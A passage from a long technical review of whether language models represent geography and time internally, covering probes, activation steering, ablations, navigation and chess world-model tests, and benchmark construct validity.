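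The results for the other models are harder to trust. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 ordered pairs at about chance or worse however far apart the events were, even though they got the year right for 53% to 75% of events. Gemma 2 scored 36% on events from the same year, which is worse than guessing, so some answers may have failed the automatic check for reasons other than being wrong. Qwen 2.5's published score is 81.1% for gaps of 1, 10 and 100 years but 57.5% for a gap of 5. A copying error seems more likely than a real pattern.

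Rewording the date in a question also lowered scores. GPT-4 answered 43.3% of a set of news questions correctly when they named a year. Only 30.5% of the questions were answered correctly both in that version and in one that replaced the year with a phrase such as "5 years ago", although the models could work out which year the phrase meant.

Llama 3.1 tended to date events too recently, which resembles forward telescoping. Since the events went back to 1750 and the model was unlikely to give future dates, its dates for old events had much more room to be too late than too early. It may also give recent years more often because they are common in text. Wallat and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

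### Sorting a list, with and without written reasoning

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, made sure that missing knowledge could not explain ordering errors. They asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and kept only events it dated correctly, one for each year of the twentieth century. They then gave it shuffled lists to sort, with 20 trials for each length. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the share of correct pairs is (1 + τ)/2:

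| Events in the list | Lists in exactly the right order | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 93.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 83% |

The collapse in exact-order scores exaggerates how quickly GPT-4.1 got worse as lists grew longer, because one wrong pair makes the whole list count as wrong and a list of 20 events contains 190 pairs. The share of correct pairs hardly changed between five and 20 events and fell substantially only in the longest lists. The perfect score on two events comes from just 20 trials, and a model with 94% accuracy would get all 20 right about 29% of the time.

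GPT-4.1 still put events in an order that contradicted its own dates. When most events were at least 50 to 200 years apart, the share of lists in exactly the right order rose only to 55% for five events and 20% for ten, and no list of 15 or more was fully correct. Spacing the events this widely should have removed most of the errors if they came from an imprecise internal timeline, so at least some of them seem to arise while the model is producing the list.

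GPT-4.1 may instead recite memorised sequences, as it appears to have done when sorting US presidents. It sorted 10% of lists of 20 presidents exactly. When the list contained all 43 (the researchers left out Cleveland and Trump, who served non-consecutive terms), it put them in almost perfect order but added presidents who weren't on the list in 95% of trials. Reciting the sequence works for the full list, but sorting a subset requires comparing the dates of presidents who don't follow one another in the sequence.

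Letting the models reason in writing before they answered removed the problem. With extended thinking, which allowed up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted every list of presidents perfectly. Without it, Claude did about as well as GPT-4.1. GPT-5 was perfect at medium and high reasoning effort and nearly perfect at low effort, but at minimal effort its exact-order score collapsed on longer lists.

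Newer models have overtaken all the models in the ordering studies, so GPT-4's and GPT-4.1's scores don't show what the best models can do today. The perfect scores also come from a small set of very well-known people. In one published example of its reasoning, Claude wrote down the presidents' terms of office, then removed the presidents who weren't on the list and sorted the rest. As with coordinates, a model that has written out the dates can compare them as numbers without using an internal timeline.

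## Whether answers depend on the decoded positions

To test whether a model answers from decoded positions, a researcher can use a probe to move Reno inside it. Suppose the probe reads longitude from Reno's activation h as w·h + b, where w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant. The smallest change that moves the decoded longitude by δ degrees is

h′ = h + δw/‖w‖²

A researcher asks the model for the direction from San Diego to Reno, replaces h with h′ at the last token of "Reno" in a chosen layer, and runs the remaining layers. Reno lies 2.6 degrees west of San Diego, so a model that compares the two longitudes to answer should switch from "northwest" to "northeast" once the edit shifts Reno's decoded longitude more than about 2.6 degrees east. If the answer switched only after a shift of 40 degrees, the model would probably not be comparing the longitudes.

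The probe's weights are not always the best direction for a push, because pushing along them can change other properties too. Suppose the first number in an activation is a city's longitude plus its fame, and the second is its fame alone. The best probe for longitude subtracts the second number from the first. Pushing along its weights raises the first number and lowers the second, which moves Reno east but also makes it less famous. Subtracting the average activation of western cities from that of eastern cities gives a direction that changes only longitude, if the two groups are equally famous on average.

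### Taking a position away

Researchers can also remove a property from an activation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which is about the language a model writes in, does this with the formula

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

where d is a direction of length 1 and μ is the average activation. The formula gives every activation the same average value along d and leaves the rest alone. If a researcher removes longitude from both Reno and San Diego, a model that relies on it can only guess which city is further west, but it should still know which is further north.

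Removing one direction may leave other traces of longitude. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) describes a more thorough method from Elazar and colleagues (2021), which repeatedly trains a new probe on what is left and removes the direction it finds.

A push tests whether changing the longitude is enough to change the answer, while removal tests whether the model needs the longitude to answer correctly. A model might normally use longitude but fall back on the fact that Nevada is east of California when longitude is missing, so a push would change its answer but removal would not.

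Some decodable information may have no effect in either test. Gurnee and Tegmark give this warning, citing Ravichander and colleagues, and add that training favours activations that would help with any later question. A model may therefore compute a location that the current question doesn't require. A probe may also derive a longitude from facts about deserts and casinos that the model uses only to talk about those subjects.

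### Neurons that follow place and time

A neuron in these models uses its input weights to compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Depending on the result, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its output weights, back to the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found individual neurons that tracked the locations of places or the dates of people and works. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates or dates, although the researchers used the probes to find them.

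One neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and set the neuron's activation to a range of values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they show, a song, a film and a book. But they set the activation on every token, including the last one, where the model predicts the next digit. The neuron may only make higher digits more likely, without changing anything else the model would say about the book's age. Asking the model whether the book is older than another one would help test this.

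They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, most of these passages described climates. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which cuts the correct token's probability to about an eighth if the researchers used natural logarithms, as is standard. For the other space neuron, seven of the ten most affected predictions were of the word "Europe" or the start of a phrase such as "Western Europe". For the time neurons, most were of song and album titles.

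Gurnee and Tegmark call such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. The ablations show that these neurons affect predictions, but a neuron that helps the model write "Europe" could label a region, and one that helps with climates could label the tropics. The researchers didn't test whether changing a space neuron would change where the model locates a place.

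### Pushing Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen and colleagues tried to move the decoded positions of cities in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. They gave it a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and changed the city's activation at the twelfth layer in 80 small steps. Pushing the decoded position away from the true one lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Pushing it closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 points, though the gain was statistically significant.

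Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do. But if a fall of 50 points took accuracy nearly to zero, the model must have been wrong about roughly half the cities at the start, so it had plenty of room to improve. The pushes towards and away from the true positions may also have differed greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the remaining error by a fixed percentage. If that were 5%, 80 steps towards the true position would shrink an error of 500 km to 8 km, but 80 steps away would increase it to about 25,000 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the push away may have produced an activation unlike that of any city.

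Williams also criticizes Chen and colleagues for scoring answers by whether they were true, although GPT-Neo was trained only to predict probable text, and for not comparing the effect of matching the real map with that of matching word statistics. The first criticism probably matters less here, because the true country is usually also the most probable continuation. But without the comparison, we can't tell whether the push disturbed a map or a set of word associations that resembles one.

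In a more specific test, they trained a classifier to read a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then changed Tokyo's activation at an earlier layer until the probe's output moved towards Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change its answer.

Country labels could produce this pattern too. Suppose an activation consists of 100 switches, one per country, and the probe's weight on each switch is that country's longitude. If the weights have a root mean square of 60 degrees, ‖w‖² is 100 × 60², or 360,000. Moving a Japanese city's decoded longitude from 138 degrees east to Argentina's 64 degrees west requires δ = −202. By the formula for a push, Japan's switch changes by −202 × 138/360,000 and falls from 1 to 0.92, while Argentina's changes by −202 × (−64)/360,000 and rises from 0 to 0.04.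 The decoded longitude is now exactly Argentina's, but Japan's switch is still by far the strongest, so a model that reads the switches would still answer "Japan".

Evidence that models use some relations between activations is stronger for capitals. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick extracted the vector that a model added to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed a question about China could make it answer "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and the relation between a country and its capital is not a position, but the experiment shows that a model can use the same step between activations for many countries.

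### Positions described in the prompt

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They found directions in its activations for six spatial relations, added one of them at the final token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction 74.3% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between relations. Out of 100 attempts for each relation, the answer matched in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind".

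Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word. They also added the direction just before the model answered, so they may have raised the probability of the word "left" without changing where the model represents the cup. A better test would be to ask the model which object is nearer to something further left, so that the correct answer is "the cup" or "the table".

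*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the same spatial information for different tasks. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to follow a list of movements and report the final position. When the researchers replaced its activations with those from a run with a different position, its answers shifted towards that position. Replacements worked best in layers 14 to 18 and had little effect in the final layers. Unlike Tehenan and colleagues' intervention, they took effect long before the model produced its answer.

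They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on the movement task, while removing other features made almost no difference. The reported fall of 29% on a task about turning left and right is harder to trust. No model scored above 28% on that task, so the fall can't be in percentage points, and the researchers describe the scores as near chance. Their probes also couldn't decode the direction a person was facing, so it's unclear what the removed features represented.

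Only 12% to 18% of the features overlapped between tasks. An and colleagues conclude that the models have fragments of spatial information rather than a map that serves every task. The low overlap supports this, but they analysed a different layer for each task, the one where probing worked best. A model could represent the same position with different features at different layers.

### Following the curve

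A straight push can also fail because the positions lie on a curve. If January is at (1, 0) on the calendar circle and July is at (−1, 0), the straight path between them passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from every month. A path around the circle would pass through the months in between.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's output distributions, meaning the probabilities it gave to each possible answer. To compare two distributions p and q, they used the Hellinger distance, ‖√p − √q‖/√2, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for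 distributions that don't overlap. The table gives the correlation between distances in the activations and distances along the output curve, or along a surface in the case of the grid:

| Task | Distance along the curve or surface of activations | Straight-line distance between activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
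| 5 × 5 grid learned from the prompt | 0.99 | 0.90 |

When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the model sometimes favoured unrelated words. In the four tasks without a grid, straight moves took the outputs on average 2.8 times as far from the model's normal ones as moves along the curve did. On the grid, the researchers could change the vertical position while hardly changing the horizontal one, as one would want to do with latitude and longitude.

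These are among the best demonstrations that the shape of the activations matters for the answers. But in all of these tasks the position is the answer or, on the grid, directly determines the next word. In the four main tasks, the researchers also intervened at layer 28 of 32, where little processing remains, so some match between activations and outputs is expected. To give the direction from San Diego to Reno, by contrast, a model would have to combine the two cities' positions. Wurgaft and colleagues leave cases like this, where position is an intermediate quantity, to future work.

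They didn't test real geography either, where curvature could matter. If a model places cities on a globe, the straight line from Tokyo to Buenos Aires passes within about 800 km of the Earth's centre, and activations along most of that line would not correspond to any place.

### What else a push can do

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined how such experiments mislead, using 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. One problem is that the same nominal push ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's size across Qwen3 models. Wu and colleagues therefore scaled each push to the activation's size, using h′ = h + c‖h‖d, where d again has length 1 and c sets the strength. The intended effect grew with c at first, then declined as stronger pushes disrupted the model's output. A wrong answer after a large push may therefore result only from this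 disruption.

The choice of layer also matters. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in questions about months, weekdays and clock times, changes related to the input had more effect in early layers and changes related to the output had more effect in late ones. A change made in a late layer may therefore affect the model's choice of the word "northeast" rather than its representation of where Reno is. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested them on others, to avoid picking whichever layer gave the desired result.

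They also required that the direction for Paris make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, that the direction for Tokyo do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that random pushes of equal size worked much less well than learned ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, its method had a success score of 0.56, but the same pushes spoiled 21% of previously correct answers about other concepts.

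Random directions are a necessary but weak control. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. A random push therefore barely affects associations such as "desert" or "Pacific", and can't show whether a longitude push works through them. Pushes of equal size towards a dry climate or closeness to the ocean would be a harder test.

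Associations can affect the score in Wu and colleagues' Paris example, because they scored it on the words "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French", which all become more likely if the model writes more about Paris. They also decoded the coordinates of 45 cities from all 17 models, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68, but they didn't move any city to a new position.

### Moving one city and asking about everything

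A decisive test would move one city and check many answers at once. Suppose a researcher pushes Reno east by 7.5 degrees and then by 15, keeping its latitude the same. The second push puts it near Denver. A model that uses the decoded position should give these answers:

| Question | No push | 7.5° east | 15° east |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction from San Diego (NE, NW, SE or SW) | Northwest | Northeast | Northeast |
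| Direction from Salt Lake City (N, E, S or W) | West | South | East |
| Distance to Salt Lake City | 690 km | 140 km | 620 km |
| Distance to San Francisco | 300 km | 900 km | 1,540 km |
| Time zone | Pacific | Mountain | Mountain |
| Time when the sun is highest (universal time) | About 20:00 | About 19:30 | About 19:00 |
| North or south of San Diego | North | North | North |

The distance to Salt Lake City is especially useful because it should fall and then rise again. A push that only made the word "east" more likely could change the directions, but there would be no reason to expect this pattern. State labels could explain some of the changes, but if they did, the answers should jump when the strongest label changes instead of shifting with each degree. The time zone is a weaker check because the model might look it up from "Nevada". The time when the sun is highest depends on longitude,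 apart from a small seasonal variation, and not on state borders. The last row should stay the same, as should answers about Reno's population and casinos.

A brief search found no published experiment that does this for a real city. The closest is by Chen and colleagues, who shifted a model's representation of Tokyo but checked only the country, using a separate classifier to read it.

If the answers didn't change, the researcher might have chosen the wrong direction, layer or token. Replacing Reno's whole activation with Denver's would help to tell these apart. If the model still answered as though the city were Reno, it must be getting the city's location from somewhere else, and pushing the activation there couldn't be expected to work. If it answered as though the city were Denver, its answers would depend on something in that activation, but apparently not on the longitude that the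 probe decodes.

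## Whether the structure carries over to new places and new questions

A map should let its user add a new place and then answer new questions about it. Researchers can test this by training a model on a city it has never encountered, or by interrupting a route it has practised. Neither test requires probing the model's activations or changing them along a decoded direction.

### A city known only by its distances

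In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 extra training on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos that didn't name these cities. Paris, for example, was "City 50337". The statements placed it 16,900 km from Sydney and north of Kinshasa, among other clues, but never gave its country or real name. Each named city in the statements was at least 2,000 km from the unnamed one, so the model couldn't identify Paris from a nearby place such as Versailles.

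When the researchers asked which city a number stood for, the trained models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned the five names but not which number each one matched would score at most 20%. The models also picked a common local food from five options 57% of the time, even though the other four came from nearby countries. They answered without writing out any reasoning first.

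No single statement is enough to find the city. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney puts it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city leaves at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third distance usually shows which is correct. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded the results, so the model had to combine many statements that it had seen at different times. The model failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them.

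This requires more than stored facts about City 50337, but it may not require coordinates. GPT-3.5 may have read many distances from Paris in its original training, and the extra training may have linked City 50337 to Paris because the distances were similar, though the random error kept them from matching exactly. But the researchers chose countries at random before choosing cities, so many of the named cities are in small countries, and few texts are likely to give their distances from Paris. The models also estimated distances to far-off cities they hadn't trained on, with a typical error of 283 km.

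The models' errors were larger for cities within 2,000 km, perhaps because their training included few such short distances. A model might therefore name Paris correctly but get its distance from Brussels wrong. A model that used the same map for both questions should get both right.

The models also favoured famous cities. When the unnamed city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul", even when the statements included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Yet it could tell Paris from London, which are also about 350 km apart, so an imprecise map can't fully explain the error. Treutlein and colleagues used five famous cities for this reason, and the 56% is weak evidence about less famous ones. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the same five, including on the shorter distances.

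### Cities that don't exist

GPT-3.5 only had to connect a new label to a city it had already learned about. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested whether a model can add an entirely new place. Park trained small models from scratch on 5,075 real cities, identified only by codes such as "c_0865". The models were trained on answers to up to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are, how large a triangle three cities form, and whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others, but never on coordinates.

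The internal map depended on the kind of question used in training. Models trained only on distances arranged the cities in threads, while those trained only on angles arranged them on a surface. Models trained on two or three kinds of question had more similar arrangements, even when their training had no kind of question in common. In the model trained on all seven kinds, the top principal components showed a recognisable world map without any probe.

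Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and trained the seven-task model further on one kind of question about them, mixed with some of the original data. If the model uses one map for everything, learning a city's location from one kind of question should help with the other six. The model improved on all the tasks after training on angles, but after training on distances it could use the new cities only in distance questions.

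Distance questions also interfered with what the model learned from other questions. When a model was trained on two kinds of question and one was distance, it did worse than a model trained on only the better of the two. A probe trained on the ordinary cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when distance was one of the two tasks. A model trained on the new cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their ocean location didn't cause the errors.

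Park suggests that training on distances stores the new cities in parts of the activations that the other tasks don't use. So a model can have a shared map of the places it learned first and still fail to add new ones to it. GPT-3.5 did identify City 50337 as Paris from distances and directions, most likely because it already had a representation of Paris, including its country and its food, to which training could attach the new label. Park's model had no existing representation of a town in the middle of the Atlantic.

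### Two routes to the same junction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised two tests that look only at which continuations a model allows. Suppose a street has four junctions, P, Q, R and S, from west to east, and every trip starts at P. After some directions, these are the steps that can follow:

| Directions so far | Current junction | West | East | East, then east again |
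| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East | Q | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| East, east, west | Q | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| East, east | R | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

The first two trips end at Q, so a model with a map should allow exactly the same continuations after both. It should also distinguish Q from R. The next step alone can't test this, because both junctions allow a step east or west. The difference appears only after two steps in the same direction. For example, two steps east from Q lead to S, but two steps east from R run off the end of the street.

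A model can therefore look almost perfect without keeping track of its position. On a street with 1,000 junctions, a model that always allowed both directions would be wrong only at the two ends.

### Detours in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained models from scratch on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route was a list of compass directions from one junction to the next. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the lengths of the streets, and a third from random walks. In the last three rows of this table, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen step with a random legal one:

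| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next step is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current junction | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations after two trips to one junction | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Continuations that separate two junctions, correctly identified | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
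| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each step | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The shortest-route model's position could be decoded 91% of the time, but the steps it allowed usually depended on how it had reached the junction, so the model didn't use that position consistently.

The two continuation scores are strict, however, because a continuation counts as allowed only if the model gives every step a probability above 1%. A tiny difference near that threshold therefore counts as a failure. We would also expect a model trained on shortest routes to give almost no probability to a legal step in the wrong direction. The detour results don't depend on the threshold.

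In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In the published experiment, 1% is the chance of a forced detour at each step. The shortest-route model's success rate fell to 69% when the detours were random and to 66% when the researchers forced the legal step that the model ranked last.

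The shortest-route training set has about 41 tokens per route, which leaves about 38 steps after subtracting the start, the destination and the end marker. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the chance of at least one in 38 steps is 1 − 0.99³⁸, or 32%. If the test routes were about as long, roughly a third of them contained a forced detour and about the same share failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

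The researchers also tried to draw each model's map from the routes it produced. They kept the real junctions and added streets only where the routes required them. The random-walk model's map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and many streets that would have to pass over others. As a check, they put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the model's own, and the map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

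But the random-walk model handled detours almost perfectly, with a 97% success rate when half its steps could be overridden. This doesn't fit the statement in MIT's article that detours made all the navigation models fail. An incoherent map can evidently be good enough for rerouting, though it might still fail on other questions, such as how far apart two junctions are in a straight line.

### Searching for the moves that break a model

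Random detours find weaknesses only by luck. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for weaknesses deliberately in chess. They trained 24 models on lists of moves and had each play Black against opponents that made only legal moves. The opponent won the test if the model made an illegal move. Every model made at least one.

The model trained to predict the next token in ten million random games made an illegal move in far more games against some opponents than against others. It did so in 17% of games when White played the legal moves that the model itself rated most likely, in 67% when White moved at random, and in 97% when White chose whichever move made an illegal reply most probable.

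Another opponent chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the model used the decoded board to choose its moves, this attack should have been effective. The model made an illegal move in 54% of these games, fewer than against random play. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next move.

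In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) suggest what such models track instead. They trained a model of the board game Othello to output the board after a series of moves. Even when that board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the right legal next moves. The model had apparently kept only the information about the position needed to continue the game.

In the street example, this would mean treating Q and R as the same place because both allow a step east or west. The researchers tested nearly the same case, with up to five positions in a line. They gave each model small new tasks whose answers depended only on the position, then compared how it extended those answers to other trips. Models treated two different positions more alike when the same next steps were legal from both.

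### Accurate orbits and inconsistent forces

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa distinguishes predicting well on one task from having ideas that carry over to new ones. Vafa's example is Kepler, who could predict where the planets would appear, and Newton, whose law of gravitation also covered cannonballs and tides. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

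They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true values. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this relation should have been able to predict the rest, but this model's predictions were poor.

In a larger test, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on the model's force predictions for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they ran the program on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

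The five formulas are weaker evidence that the model applies five different laws, because the program will find some formula even if the predictions are mostly noise, and noise would probably produce a different one each time. Either way, the model couldn't use what it had learned about orbits to work out forces.

A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the orbit alone doesn't reveal the force, which might make forces an unfair test. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this by giving the model two true force values from each test orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

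### Small models and narrow training

These results may be weak evidence about large language models. The taxi, chess and orbit models had between 86 million and 1.5 billion weights, and each learned from one kind of sequence. A model trained only on shortest routes sees no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. A language model's training text describes the same city in timetables, novels and weather reports, and Park's results suggest that training on varied questions makes a shared map more likely. Park warns, however, that the findings may not apply to large models trained on natural data.

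GPT-4 identified the unnamed cities better than GPT-3.5 did, which supports this reply, but large models have failed related tests. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two descriptions left the same seating plans possible, it accepted the same further statements after both only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53% of the time.

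The 2025 study includes a small experiment with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, though newer models may do better. The experiment tested how the models use information in a prompt, so it doesn't show whether they have a usable map of real places.

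The kind of training data matters as well as the size of the model. In Manhattan, the random-walk model did best, but it also had more weights than the shortest-route model and about 30 times as many training routes. The model trained on altered shortest routes handled detours no better than the shortest-route model, even though it had about ten times as many training routes and was as large as the random-walk model.

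*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compares models of equal size, each trained on a million small grids. Every grid had new names for its junctions, so the models had to work out each grid's layout from the prompt. One model learned to continue random walks. Another was given a walk through every junction and learned to give the shortest route between two of them.

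The random-walk model formed something much more like a map. A probe on its eighth layer recovered the junctions' coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. The model also chose legal steps 98.3% of the time on 5 × 5 grids after training only on 4 × 4 grids. The shortest-route model was perfect on its own task but found only 3.6% of routes from one edge of a 5 × 5 grid to the other.

To see whether the models used their maps, the researchers erased the activations of all earlier direction words, one layer at a time. When the random-walk model had to complete a loop of four or more steps, erasing them at an early layer ruined its answers, but erasing them at the eighth of its 12 layers or any later one made no difference. By then the model had turned the directions into a position. The shortest-route model depended on the direction words throughout. Extra training with random walks in the prompt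 made this model more flexible but didn't remove the dependence.

The comparison is imperfect because the random-walk model learned from all 120 steps of each walk, while the other learned only from the short routes it had to produce. Chess results also complicate the pattern. When playing against random moves, the model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 15% for a model trained on eight million games in which a strong chess program played White. But the second model may just have had fewer chances to make an illegal move because it won sooner.

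### Maps built from a prompt

In training, Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk model had to build a map from a prompt a million times. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models can build such a map and then use it. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave the models a long random walk over it, written as a list of words. As the list grew, the models' activations for the words usually came to reflect the grid's layout.

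The models reliably continued the walk when it was already part of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in a new reply. The layout was equally clear in the activations in both cases, so a worse map can't explain the difference.

A harder task added examples of a rule after the walk, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights mostly failed. They did best on the 4 × 4 grid, where they got about 40% correct.

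Even that figure may have little to do with the map. For the two-step rule, the six example pairs contain 12 of the 16 words, and the question contains another. A model that ruled out those 13 and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time.

When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, the models usually did much better, so difficulty with the rule can't be the whole explanation. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the layout was largely "inert" in this task, meaning it could be decoded but did little to produce the answers. The same structure can still affect answers to a different question. On a similar grid, Wurgaft and colleagues had changed a model's next word by moving its activations, but in their task the position directly determined that word.

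Written reasoning helped somewhat. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were close to perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, got models to make more use of such maps by adding up to 32 worked examples before the question. Each worked example had its own random walk, examples of the rule and a correct answer. The words were names of fruits, placed on different squares each time. The worked examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families, and they helped even when they used a grid of a different shape.

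Worked examples did not make the layout easier to decode, but they moved it to a different part of the activations and made the answers depend on it more. The researchers erased the part that encoded the layout and, for comparison, an unrelated part of the same size. The extra damage from erasing the layout rather than the unrelated part was greater when the prompt contained worked examples.

Lepori and colleagues had also tried putting solved examples first, without success. Matsutani and colleagues point out that those prompts had at most three examples and kept every word in the same place, so a model could copy answers or rule words out instead of using the layout. They acknowledge that such shortcuts explain part of their own improvement.

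Researchers could try the same approach on the Reno question by first showing a model the correct directions for other pairs of cities whose states suggest the wrong answer, then asking for the direction from San Diego to Reno. The answers should vary across the worked examples, so that the model can't succeed just by learning to avoid "northeast".

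## What this changes in capability evaluation

Researchers usually name a benchmark after an ability, such as geospatial reasoning, but the benchmark contains only a particular set of questions. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the named ability. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

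At least 27% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed took some of their questions from whatever was readily available. They give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. A geography test built from textbook examples would have a similar flaw, since textbooks print the Reno question together with its answer.

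A sensible test may still not support the conclusion researchers draw from it. Truong and colleagues asked models which city lies at given coordinates, then shifted the coordinates by random amounts, typically up to about a kilometre. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 82% for the country and between 6% and 9% for the city. They take this as a sign that the models understand coordinates and haven't memorised them. But a kilometre is about a hundredth of a degree, so a model that had memorised a rough table, with Paris at 49 north and 2 east, would do as well after the shift as before it.

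### Crediting a model with too much

Evaluators can wrongly credit a model with a map because a probe recovers coordinates or because the model answers familiar questions well. Inferring understanding from good answers is usually safe with people, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why it can fail with models. The paper defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions that people answer entirely correctly only if they apply a concept correctly. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. The same exam is a valid test of models if they misunderstand the concept in the same ways people do.

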